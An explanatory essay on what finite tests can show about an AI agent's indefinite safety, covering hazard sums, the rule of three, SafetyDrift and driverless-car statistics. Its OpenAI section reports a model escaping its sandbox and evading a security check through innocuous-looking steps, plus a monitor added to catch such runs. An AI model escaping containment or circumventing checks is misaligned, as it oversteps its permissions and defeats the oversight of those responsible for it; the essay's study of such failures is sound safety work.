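# Inferring indefinite safety from finite tests of AI agents

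## What does it mean for an agent to be safe indefinitely, and what can a test observe?

An AI agent chooses actions in a loop, receiving the result of each action before it chooses the next. A coding agent, for instance, edits a file, runs the program, reads the error message and edits again. Developers test agents before releasing them, but every test ends, whether after an hour, after a thousand tasks or when the money runs out. Many agents that pass then run with no planned end date, monitoring a company's servers or answering its mail. Calling such an agent safe makes a claim about a period that nobody has observed. The problem of how far finite tests can support that claim predates language models, since operating systems and telephone exchanges also run with no planned end.

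### The long-running model at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of one of its models because the model had acted in unwanted ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose one built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry.

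In one incident, the model was told to post its results only in the company's internal chat system, but the instructions for its benchmark task were to publish them on a public site. The model followed the benchmark instructions, and to do so it escaped the sandbox meant to isolate it from the outside world, after about an hour of looking for a way out. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. In another incident, the model looked for solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security check blocked it, it got around the check through steps that each looked acceptable on their own.

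OpenAI made four changes. It turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, because it had found that its models got worse at this as runs grew longer. It added a monitor that can pause a session and that reviews the whole run, whereas earlier controls looked at single actions. It also gave users a better view of what a long session was doing. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and some weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so testing needs to be combined with monitored deployment and the ability to pause or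 roll back.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who comments on AI at thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing and for publishing a candid account, but he doubted the repair. He argued that using each round of deployment to find the underlying problem can work, but that using it "to patch the marginal issue over and over" leaves the developer on a time bomb. He thinks the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts without removing its readiness to make them. A test built from known failures, such as the replay, is good evidence about those failures, but it is evidence about unknown ones only to the extent that the repair reached a shared cause. The memory training may have reached one, since OpenAI reports that the trained model stayed aligned through longer runs, but a small set of replays cannot establish this. Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company announced a two-week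 pause in part of its training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox in a separate incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company's largest planned run was still on hold.

### Episode, horizon, exposure, operational profile

OpenAI advises that an evaluation should match real use in both the mix of situations and the length of the runs. Three terms help to keep these apart. An *episode* is one test run of an agent, from a fixed start to an end. The *horizon* is the length of time, or number of steps, that a test or a claim covers, and a claim's horizon may be unlimited. *Exposure* is the total amount of operation in which a failure could occur, summed over time and over copies of the agent. A thousand copies that each run for one hour give the same exposure as one copy that runs for a thousand hours, but a tester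 who sees only the short runs can't directly observe what an agent does in its second hour.

In software reliability engineering, the *operational profile* is the mix of situations, with their frequencies, that a system meets in deployment, and the term applies equally to an agent. Briand (2010), in lecture slides on the subject, points out that reliability is by definition relative to a specified environment, so testers who want to make statements about the field must test under similar conditions. Suppose an agent that looks after a company's files wrongly deletes something once in a million archiving jobs and once in ten thousand clean-up jobs. If clean-ups are 1% of its work, it fails about twice per million jobs. If they are half of its work, the same agent fails about fifty times per million. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes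 a gap that engineers at Bell Labs found between the reliability they expected of a large industrial system and the reliability they measured in beta testing, and attributes it to differences in operational profile.

### What a finite run can refute

The formal treatment of claims that something never happens comes from work on programs that run several processes at once. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties one might want to prove about such programs into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Theorists already had versions of both for programs that halt. But Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that few multiprocess algorithms were meant to halt, so he needed notions that made sense for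 programs that weren't.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the pair its standard formal shape. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce lies in the set. Then:

- P is a *safety property* if, for every infinite run σ that violates P, there is a step i such that the first i states of σ, followed by any continuation whatever, still violate P.
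- P is a *liveness property* if every finite run α has at least one continuation β such that α followed by β satisfies P.

The definition of safety requires that the bad event occur at an identifiable point and that nothing afterwards can make up for it. "The agent never deletes a file without permission" is a safety property. "The agent eventually answers every request" is a liveness property, because however long a request has waited, the answer may still come. Adding a deadline, such as "within 24 hours", makes it a safety property, because a missed deadline occurs at a definite time and cannot be undone. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Finish moving the archive, and delete nothing on the way" combines the liveness property of finishing the move with the safety property of deleting nothing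 during it.

*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) explains the distinction with an imaginary "ghost monitor", which watches an endless run one observation at a time and keeps a list of the verdicts still possible. For the file agent and the rule against unauthorised deletion, the list starts with "kept" and "broken". A wrongful deletion permanently removes "kept", but no number of clean days removes "broken", because the agent could still delete a file wrongly the next day unless it is switched off. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) states the general point in terms of prefixes, the finite beginnings of runs. If a run violates a safety property, some finite prefix of that run definitively refutes the property. The properties that a finite prefix can confirm are the complements of safety properties, such as "the agent will at some point delete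 a file without permission", so a test can refute the claim that the agent will never do this but cannot confirm it.

A test can refute the claim that an agent is safe only if the violation happens within the episode and a person or program recognises it. A test that stopped OpenAI's model after half an hour could not have included an escape that took an hour to find. When every step looks acceptable alone, the evidence is still finite, but it is spread over a long stretch of the run, so a check on single actions will miss it.

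A test can also miss a behaviour because the testers didn't provoke it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that an evaluation can establish that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Their example is a test of finding and exploiting a common type of software flaw, in which GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on 5% of cases. With different supporting software around the same model, the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. This example concerns what a model can do, while safety in deployment also depends on what it tends to do. In both cases, a test that finds no problem may reflect how the testers asked.

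Testing every possible run is impractical. Lamport observed in 1977 that even a few processes running side by side produce too many possible sequences to test, and an agent that reads free text from the outside world faces far more. A proof can cover all runs at once, typically by using an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves.

### Four claims that share the word "safe"

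People who say that an agent is safe to leave running may mean any of four things, some much stronger than others. Suppose the company runs 20 copies of the file agent around the clock, or 175,200 agent-hours a year, and let "failure" mean a deletion without permission.

| Claim | For the file agent | If one wrongful deletion occurs in year three |
|---|---|---|
| It never fails | No possible run, of any length, contains a wrongful deletion | The claim is false |
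| The probability that it ever fails is at most ε | At most 1 chance in 1,000 of any wrongful deletion, by any copy, over unlimited time | The claim could still be true, but the deletion is strong evidence against it |
| It fails at most r times per unit of operation | On average at most 1 wrongful deletion per 100,000 agent-hours, or about 1.75 a year | No conflict: the claim allows for about five by the end of that year |
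| It fails with probability at most ε within a stated period | At most 1 chance in 1,000 of a wrongful deletion in the first year | No conflict: the claim ended after year one |

"Never" implies the other three. A bound on the probability of ever failing implies the same bound for every shorter period, so it is much stronger than the one-year claim that uses the same number. It also requires the hazard, meaning the probability of a first failure at the next step given that none has happened so far, to fall toward zero over time, because any constant hazard above zero makes failure certain eventually. The bound doesn't limit how often the agent fails after its first failure, so in the one case in a thousand where it does fail, it might delete files every day.

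The rate is the most familiar of the four in engineering. *Experiences with Software Reliability Measurement* (1989), also from Bell Labs, calls failures per thousand hours of execution a common way to specify reliability, and on that scale the file agent's limit is 0.01. If the limit holds throughout a period, and not just as a long-run average, multiplying it by the length of the period gives the maximum expected number of failures, and the probability of at least one failure cannot exceed that number. For the first 100 agent-hours, which the 20 copies complete in five hours, the bound is 100 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 1,000. For the whole year it is 1.75, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To get a bound of 1 in 1,000 for the year this way, the company would need a rate of one failure in about 175 million agent-hours.

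The claim about a stated period doesn't cover what the agent does afterwards. If the period is a year, an agent that behaves perfectly for that year and empties the archive the next day still satisfies the claim. But it is the only one of the four claims that testers can sample directly, by running many episodes as long as the period, under conditions like those of deployment, and counting the failures. From that count they can compute a 95% confidence bound on the probability of failure. Whatever the true probability is, the method used to compute the bound gives a number at least that high in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole test. The 95% describes the reliability of the method, not the probability that this agent's true failure probability is below the bound.

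No single run can contradict a probability the way one deletion contradicts "never", so evidence about the three weaker claims comes in degrees. Engineers have mostly accepted claims of this weaker kind. The slides for RIT's course *SE 350 Software Process & Product Quality* cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal errors but cannot prove their absence, and recommend aiming at reliability instead of counting defects. That advice suits a product whose failures are a nuisance, but when a single failure would be a disaster, the user wants one of the claims about whether failure happens at all, not a failure rate.

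### Many short sessions or one long run

The file agent could be in service for a year in two ways. It might open a fresh session for each request, finish in an hour, and carry nothing over to the next. Or it might run continuously and keep a growing store of notes about what it has done and what people have told it. Its exposure may be the same in both cases, but the difficulty of testing it differs.

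When an agent is deployed in separate one-hour sessions, each one-hour test episode is a sample of what the company will later use. A company with 8,760 agent-hours for testing can run 8,760 such episodes, all at once if it has enough computers. If the agent runs continuously, the same number of hours covers only one year-long run. That run is a single observation, and it takes a year unless the testers can simulate the passage of time. Splitting the hours into one-hour tests would give them 8,760 observations of the agent's first hour but none of its later hours.

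Late in a continuous run, the agent also acts in situations that no short test contains. Its notes are long and partly wrong, and it has changed the files it works on. Its behavior may drift, making its early record a poor guide to what it does later. One way this can happen is the loss of instructions over long runs, which OpenAI found. Persistence also matters, because an agent that meets a barrier on its first day and is still running in its tenth week has had many weeks to try again.

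Short sessions keep their advantage only if they are separate. If each session of the file agent works on the same archive and reads notes left by the previous one, mistakes can build up, and the company effectively has one long run with pauses. The sessions count as repetitions of the test only if each starts from a state like those in which the test episodes started.

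## Does a small risk at every step make failure certain in the end?

An agent that runs indefinitely is certain to fail eventually if its hazard, the chance of failing at each step given that it hasn't failed yet, stays above some fixed level greater than zero. People often conclude that any agent with so many chances to fail must eventually do so, but this can be wrong if the hazard keeps falling. A short proof gives the exact condition.

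### Hazard and survival

Let h_k be the hazard at step k, the chance of a first failure there after k − 1 safe steps. A step can be an action, a task or a day, as long as the choice stays the same throughout. Let S_n be the survival probability, the probability of no failure in the first n steps. To survive n steps, the agent has to survive n − 1 steps and then get through step n, so S_n = S_(n−1) × (1 − h_n). Starting from S_0 = 1, this gives

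S_n = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_n).

The formula holds even if the steps aren't independent. If a near miss on Monday makes a failure on Tuesday more likely, Tuesday's hazard already includes that increase.

For any number x, 1 − x ≤ e^(−x). Applying this to every factor gives

S_n ≤ e^(−(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n)).

Suppose each hazard h_k is at least ε_k, and the ε_k sum to infinity. Then the exponent decreases without bound and S_n goes to zero, so the agent eventually fails with probability 1. The simplest case is a constant positive hazard, because adding the same positive number forever gives an infinite total.

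Now suppose that every hazard is below one and that the hazards have a finite sum. Then after some step m, the remaining hazards add up to at most 1/2. An agent that has survived to step m fails later with a probability no greater than that sum, so S_n is at least S_m/2 for every later n. S_m is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so the agent has a positive chance of never failing. If any hazard equalled one, S_m could be zero and the argument would not hold.

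If the hazards add up to H, and H is less than one, the same two inequalities show that the chance of never failing is between 1 − H and e^(−H). For example, if H is 0.01, the chance is about 99%.

### The result for AI agents

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state the first half of this result in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, for agents that overlook an instruction given many turns earlier, such as "ask me before deleting any email". They count occasions on which the agent could break the instruction and define the hazard relative to the whole history of the run, so two runs that have both been safe so far can have different hazards. By their Proposition 1, if the hazard on occasion k is at least ε_k after every safe history, and the ε_k add up to infinity, the agent eventually breaks the instruction with probability 1. This holds however the model's outputs, the tasks and the changes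 in the environment depend on one another.

If the hazard never drops below a fixed ε > 0, the probability of at least one violation in n occasions is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1%, this lower bound is 63% after 100 occasions and over 99% after 500. Only turns on which the agent could break the instruction count as occasions, so a week of work that never touches the inbox adds none.

Shen and colleagues warn that a positive hazard at every step does not make eventual failure certain. Their counterexample is an agent whose hazard on occasion k is 2^(−k), so it fails with probability 1/2 on the first occasion, 1/4 on the next, and so on. It is at risk every time, yet it has about a 29% chance of never failing. An agent could also reach a state from which no violation is possible, so all later hazards are zero. They say their proposition is "not a theorem that every stochastic agent must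 eventually violate safety". Their benchmark found such oversights in all seven models tested, but it doesn't supply the missing premise that the hazard stays up over thousands of occasions, because each test resumes a task only once.

The words "after every safe history" matter when copies of an agent differ in ways nobody can see. Suppose half of a company's copies have a daily hazard of 1 in 1,000 and the other half cannot fail. A copy picked at random has a hazard of 1 in 2,000 on its first day. Among the copies still running after 1,000 days, the hazard is about 1 in 3,700. No individual copy has become safer, but many of the copies that can fail have already failed. The daily hazards of a randomly picked copy have a finite sum, and that copy has a 50% chance of never failing.

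### Three agents with the same first month

Suppose the file agent from the previous section has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a wrongful deletion on its first day. Its risk over the following years depends on how that daily hazard changes. The hazard might stay constant, decline slowly to 1/(10,000 + k) on day k, or halve every year, to 1 in 20,000 throughout the second year and 1 in 40,000 throughout the third.

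| Chance of no wrongful deletion in | Constant hazard | Slow decline | Halving every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 1 year | 96.4% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 10 years | 69.4% | 73.3% | 93.0% |
| 100 years | 2.6% | 21.5% | 93.0% |
| Unlimited time | 0% | 0% | 93.0% |

The 93% comes from the sum of the hazards. The first year contributes 365 × 1/10,000 = 0.0365, and each later year contributes half as much as the one before, so the total is 0.073 and e^(−0.073) is about 0.93.

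A month of testing cannot distinguish the constant agent from the halving agent. Their hazards are identical for the whole first year, so even a million copies of each would average the same number of failures. If the halving agent's hazard fell smoothly during the year instead of dropping at the end, a thousand copies tested for 30 days would average 2.9 failures rather than 3.0, a difference far too small to notice.

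With the slow decline, the agent is still certain to fail eventually, even though its hazard falls toward zero. The probability that it survives n days is exactly 10,000/(10,000 + n), which takes about a thousand years to fall below 3%. Showing that an agent keeps getting safer is therefore not enough to show that it might never fail. The hazard must also fall fast enough for the sum of the daily hazards to be finite.

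Hazards also add up across copies of an agent. If the company uses 20 halving agents that fail independently, the chance that none of them ever wrongly deletes a file is 0.93 to the power of 20, or about 23%. If it also adds a new copy every year, and each new copy starts with a hazard of 1 in 10,000 regardless of what the earlier ones did, the fleet's total hazard never falls to zero. Some copy will then eventually fail, even though each has a 93% chance of never failing. A company that regularly replaces its agent with a new version has the same problem if every version starts with the old risk.

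### SafetyDrift and the missing exit

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) concludes that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. The paper studies violations that result from a series of steps that each look harmless. For example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company.

The researchers wrote 40 tasks, ten in each of four categories, and ran Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, on each task several times in a simulated environment. This produced 357 runs of 2 to 25 steps, averaging about eight. After every step they assigned the run one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has read and the most powerful tool it has used so far, and on whether its actions can be undone. A run counts as violated when the agent has read sensitive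 data, used the network and done something irreversible.

They then estimated a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next level depends only on the current level, from 285 of the runs. The estimated chance of moving straight to the violated level is 13% per step from the mild level and 7% per step from either the elevated or the critical level. The violated level is absorbing, meaning that a run that reaches it stays there, because a sent email cannot be taken back. In this chain, the probability of eventually reaching the violated level is 1 from every starting level.

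This is because the chain does not meet the finite-sum condition. From every level, the estimated chance of a violation within the next two steps is at least 5%, so over an endless series of steps the chances add up to infinity. But a run in the chain can end only in a violation, while 171 of the 357 actual runs ended without one. The chain treats those agents as if they had kept working for ever at the same risk per step.

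| Category | Runs | Runs with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 3% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 100% |

Failure is certain in the chain because it has no absorbing state for runs that "ended without a violation". If that state were added, every run would end in one of two states, and a chain fitted to all 357 runs would reproduce the proportion that ended in each. The chance of a violation would be 52%, and separate chains for the four categories would give the shares in the table.

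The conclusion is meant for agents that never stop working, but the data provide little evidence about them. The longest run had 25 steps, so nobody knows whether a risk of 7% per step would still be 7% at step 1,000. Dhodapkar and Pishori also tested the assumption that the next level depends only on the present one, and rejected it. A model that also used the previous level predicted the next one correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a model that used only the present level.

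The labels also inflate the risk. They record that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email contained, so an agent that carefully removed the personal details can still count as a violator. An office assistant that handles confidential files and sends mail could be labeled a violator on its first day of ordinary work.

The paper cautions that in practice "agents complete tasks and stop". Its main results concern the next few steps, where the chain is more useful. In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level has an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance is below 5% from any level. A monitor built on these figures flagged 36 of 38 violating runs held back for testing, on average nearly four steps early, and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe ones.

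### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a much broader claim of inevitability about AI systems that surpass people in every domain. In a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares controlling such a system to "creating a perpetual safety machine", which he considers impossible, like a perpetual motion machine.

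Yampolskiy expects advanced systems to keep learning and eventually modify themselves, while hostile people try to misuse them. He argues that if such a system can destroy humanity, its developers get no second attempt, whereas the victim of a stolen password can choose a new one. The developers would therefore have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keep it bug-free for a century or more. Verifying the system beforehand would not be enough, he argues, because a system that changes its own code may lose its verified properties, and it could store parts of its code elsewhere. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the interview down into numbered premises, adds his unstated premise that nobody has ever built a complex software system and kept it free of bugs indefinitely.

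In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) deliberately considered the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He concluded that people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI, and wrote that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when the survival of humanity is at stake. He repeated the argument on the podcast The Great Simplification (September 2026), where he described a machine that must never make a mistake, however advanced it becomes and whoever attacks it.

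The argument conflates the claim that nobody can guarantee the safety of such a system with the claim that the system is bound to fail. Any positive hazard rules out a guarantee, but failure is certain only if the hazards sum to infinity or the hazard at some step is 1. Yampolskiy holds something close to the stronger claim, since Fridman introduces him as putting the chance that advanced AI destroys civilization above 99.99%.

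The comparison with perpetual motion doesn't show that the hazard of an AI system can't keep falling. Conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine however good the engineering, but Yampolskiy names no comparable law that would stop the hazard from falling. He does mention a survey of about 50 impossibility results, but says that they "may or may not be relevant" and that there are too few researchers to check them all. Being free of bugs is also a stricter requirement than never causing a catastrophe. A program can contain many bugs and still have a good chance of never causing a disaster, if the risk of one falls fast enough.

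I think the best reply to him is therefore that hazards can fall.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a worked example in his book *The Precipice*, which Michael Aird quotes at length in *What is existential security*. The example covers all threats to humanity's future, including AI. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90.46%.

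Ord also explains how the risk could keep falling without ever-increasing effort. Better institutions and a better understanding of the dangers reduce the risk in many later centuries at once, and the supply of dangerous new technologies may run out. Aird adds that a constant risk can be acceptable if something else ends the period first, as it does for an agent with a retirement date. The file agent doesn't need zero risk to have a 99.9% chance of getting through ten years, but it does need to meet a demanding limit, a constant daily hazard of about 1 in 3.65 million.

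Yampolskiy argues that the hazard of advanced AI will not fall. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he grants that defenders can keep up for a while, but expects the gap in intelligence to become too wide, since an attacker needs to find only one weakness. On The Great Simplification, he mentions the hope that AI will help make AI safe, and says he has heard no real counterargument so far. He dismisses this hope too quickly, because if safety work improves along with the systems, the hazard could fall even as they grow more capable. But Ord's reasons for optimism fit advanced AI less well than other cases, because a system that keeps rewriting itself may keep producing new dangers, much as a company does when it keeps launching new versions.

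A commenter on the essay *designing for perpetual control* points out that humanity is also a "perpetual learning machine", so the same logic should apply to its control of itself. The commenter still agrees with Yampolskiy that people could not control much more intelligent systems for long. The case for inevitable failure therefore has to rest on the difference in intelligence or on how the system changes, not just on the fact that it keeps changing.

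*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) applies the finite-sum condition to self-modification. A gate accepts or rejects each change that a system proposes to its own parameters. Let δ_n be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and t_n the probability if it is safe. Scrivens requires the δ_n to have a finite sum, so that the system has a chance of never adopting an unsafe change, and the t_n to have an infinite sum, so that it never stops improving.

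A gate that classifies changes by statistical features cannot meet both requirements if safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features and δ_n shrinks like a power of n, such as 1/n². Under Scrivens's assumptions, t_n is at most a constant times δ_n raised to a power between 0 and 1, so a gate that is strict enough also rejects nearly all the safe changes. In one calculation with a million proposed changes, where the δ_n may add up to 1, the best such gate accepts about 87 safe changes, while a gate that requires a proof of safety accepts about 500,000. The impossibility result does not cover some slower schedules for δ_n, but the gate still accepts few changes over any practical period.

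This partly supports Yampolskiy's case against learned filters, but it contradicts the idea that self-modification makes lasting safety impossible in principle, because a sound proof makes δ_n exactly zero. Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and it accepted 35% of safe changes, although the guarantee relied on estimated bounds on how much a change affects the model's behaviour. The proof also covers only the parameters and the written definition of safety, so it doesn't cover any code that the system keeps elsewhere, as Yampolskiy fears it could.

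### What the mathematics leaves open

Whether the hazards have a finite sum depends only on how they behave in the long run. Changing the first million of them does not change whether the sum is finite, so no test record, however long, can settle the question on its own. A developer also needs some reason to expect the hazard to stay up, fall or rise after the test ends. Repairs could lower the file agent's hazard, while a growing store of outdated notes could raise it. If its daily hazard doubled every year instead of halving, its first year would look exactly the same, but it would have only about a 32% chance of getting through five years without a wrongful deletion.

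## How much does a record without failures show about the failure rate?

Suppose the company tests its file agent in 3,000 one-hour episodes and sees no wrongful deletion. If the episodes are independent and each has the same probability p of a failure, the chance of a clean record over n episodes is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, testers rule out every p that would have made the clean record a matter of 5% luck or less, that is, every p with

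(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the record rules out any p above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean episodes needed | Time at 1,000 episodes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 hours |
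| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 300 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 82 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 820 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

The 3,000 clean episodes are therefore consistent with a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. If the company then runs 1,000 sessions a day, an agent with that rate will wrongly delete something about once a day.

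The agent's failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. To get a probability that the agent is safe, an assessor also needs a prior judgment about it, as in the Bayesian methods that Zhao, Salako and colleagues describe in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The more familiar error bars, which rely on a normal approximation, are unsuitable here because they have zero width when there are no failures, even after only three episodes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that they usually understate the uncertainty badly in small evaluations.

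For an agent that runs continuously at a constant failure rate, the evidence is counted in hours instead of episodes. Showing that the agent meets the limit of one wrongful deletion per 100,000 agent-hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 20 copies complete in 21 months. Showing that the chance of any of the 20 copies failing in a year is at most 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 years of failure-free running by all 20. In general, showing that the chance of failure in some period is at most ε takes about 3/ε failure-free periods of the same length. A failure-free year is therefore good evidence about the next few days, but it doesn't rule out a failure rate that would give the agent only a 5% chance of a second such year. It gives no useful bound for unlimited time, because any constant failure rate above zero makes failure certain eventually.

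### Calling a dangerous capability absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) applies the same reasoning to claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. The evaluator sets a threshold p₀, runs n independent trials in which the model succeeds k times, and may conclude that the success rate is below p₀ only if a model with success rate p₀ would rarely succeed k or fewer times. When k = 0, this is the rule of three. For a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the evaluator needs 2,995 trials if the model never succeeds, about 4,740 if it succeeds once, and about 6,300 if it succeeds twice.

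Evaluators who check many capabilities will clear some by luck, so Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give corrections. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of capabilities. With 20 capabilities, each gets 0.25% and needs twice as many clean trials. They applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were too small for the thresholds implied by the policy claims based on them.

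They also offer a sequential test, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability really is absent. After every trial, the evaluator compares how probable the record would be under a bad failure rate and under a good one, and stops when the evidence strongly favors either. Suppose the bad rate is 1 in 1,000, the good rate is 1 in 10,000, and the evaluator stops when the record is 20 times more probable under one than under the other. If there are no failures, the test ends after about 3,330 trials, and each failure adds about 2,560. An agent at the good rate needs roughly 4,250 trials on average, compared with about 6,300 for a test of fixed size with error rates of at most 5% in both directions.

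Sequential testing still requires at least as many clean episodes as the table above shows. If a test could pass an agent after 2,000 clean episodes, an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass at least 13% of the time. A valid 95% test can pass such an agent at most 5% of the time, so it can't stop that early. Sequential testing helps most when the test only has to detect a large difference. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), a fixed test needs 109 trials to tell a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, while a sequential test needs about 52 if the agent hasn't got worse and 34 if it has.

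The stopping rule must also be fixed in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out that neither kind of test remains valid if a team watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good. In an extreme case, a company that restarts its count after every failure without changing the agent will eventually get 3,000 clean episodes in a row from any agent that doesn't fail every time.

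In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared eight current safety benchmarks with the sample sizes that the rule of three requires. Seven were large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none could rule out 1 in 1,000. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of a clean record on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and a 12% chance on the largest benchmark, which has 2,100 questions.

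Kaur uses these numbers to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. A clean record on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than one harmful answer about whether a model's harm rate is 1% or half that. For rates below about 1 in 750, the harmful answer is stronger evidence, and at 1 in 100,000 it is more than 200 times as strong.

Skilled attackers can get more evidence from each trial. Suppose a red team trying to provoke harmful behaviour succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails in one campaign, that failure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The team has to test its methods on a model known to have the capability to establish the 90% figure, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result of such a test. Without that result, a clean record may reflect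 weak attacks, like the first attempt with GPT-4 Turbo that Barnett and Thiergart describe.

### A failure in ten billion hours

Aircraft engineers have to meet targets at the bottom of the table. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test software that may fail with a probability of at most 10^(−9) in a 10-hour mission, or about once in 10 billion hours. At that rate, the expected wait for the first failure is 1,141,550 years on a single test unit and 114 years on 10,000 units. To support the target with 95% confidence, a test without failures would have to run three times as long.

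Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought developers could rarely afford to test more than ten units. Copies of an AI agent are much cheaper than flight computers, but even a million copies would need to run for more than three years without a failure.

Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement might do better. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the rate to about a quarter of its previous value, so 23 repairs would meet the target. For a program that handles ten inputs a second, that target is about 3 × 10^(−15) per input.

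As the failure rate falls, the next bug takes longer to appear. The wait for the 23rd bug alone would be about 340,000 years, and across the six programs the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the trend continues unchanged across eleven orders of magnitude without data. A developer who retrains an agent after every failure faces the same difficulty, and retraining may also cause new failures.

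Butler and Finelli found one case in which testing is feasible. If a system handles only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure falls to 1.3 years. Few language-model agents can be tested this quickly, because a realistic episode takes minutes or hours and someone then has to judge the result.

### What 271 million driverless miles establish

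In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock made the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three, a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than they are. At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles autonomously. The required distance grows if deaths occur during the test, or if the aim is to show that the car is somewhat better than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that a demonstration would take "millions, if not billions" of miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, Strigini defended this conclusion for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence, provided that the car and the way people use it stay the same.

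Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

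Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even a record of no deaths would therefore fall just short of the 5% standard, and any death would raise the number of miles needed.

The injury figures make fewer deaths likely, but only on the assumption that injury rates predict death rates. Kaur compares this with medicine, where a substitute measure supports a claim about survival only if it predicts survival in the patients concerned. Waymo offers some evidence for the assumption. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, and its system avoided all of them when it replaced the car that started the crash and 82% when it replaced the other car.

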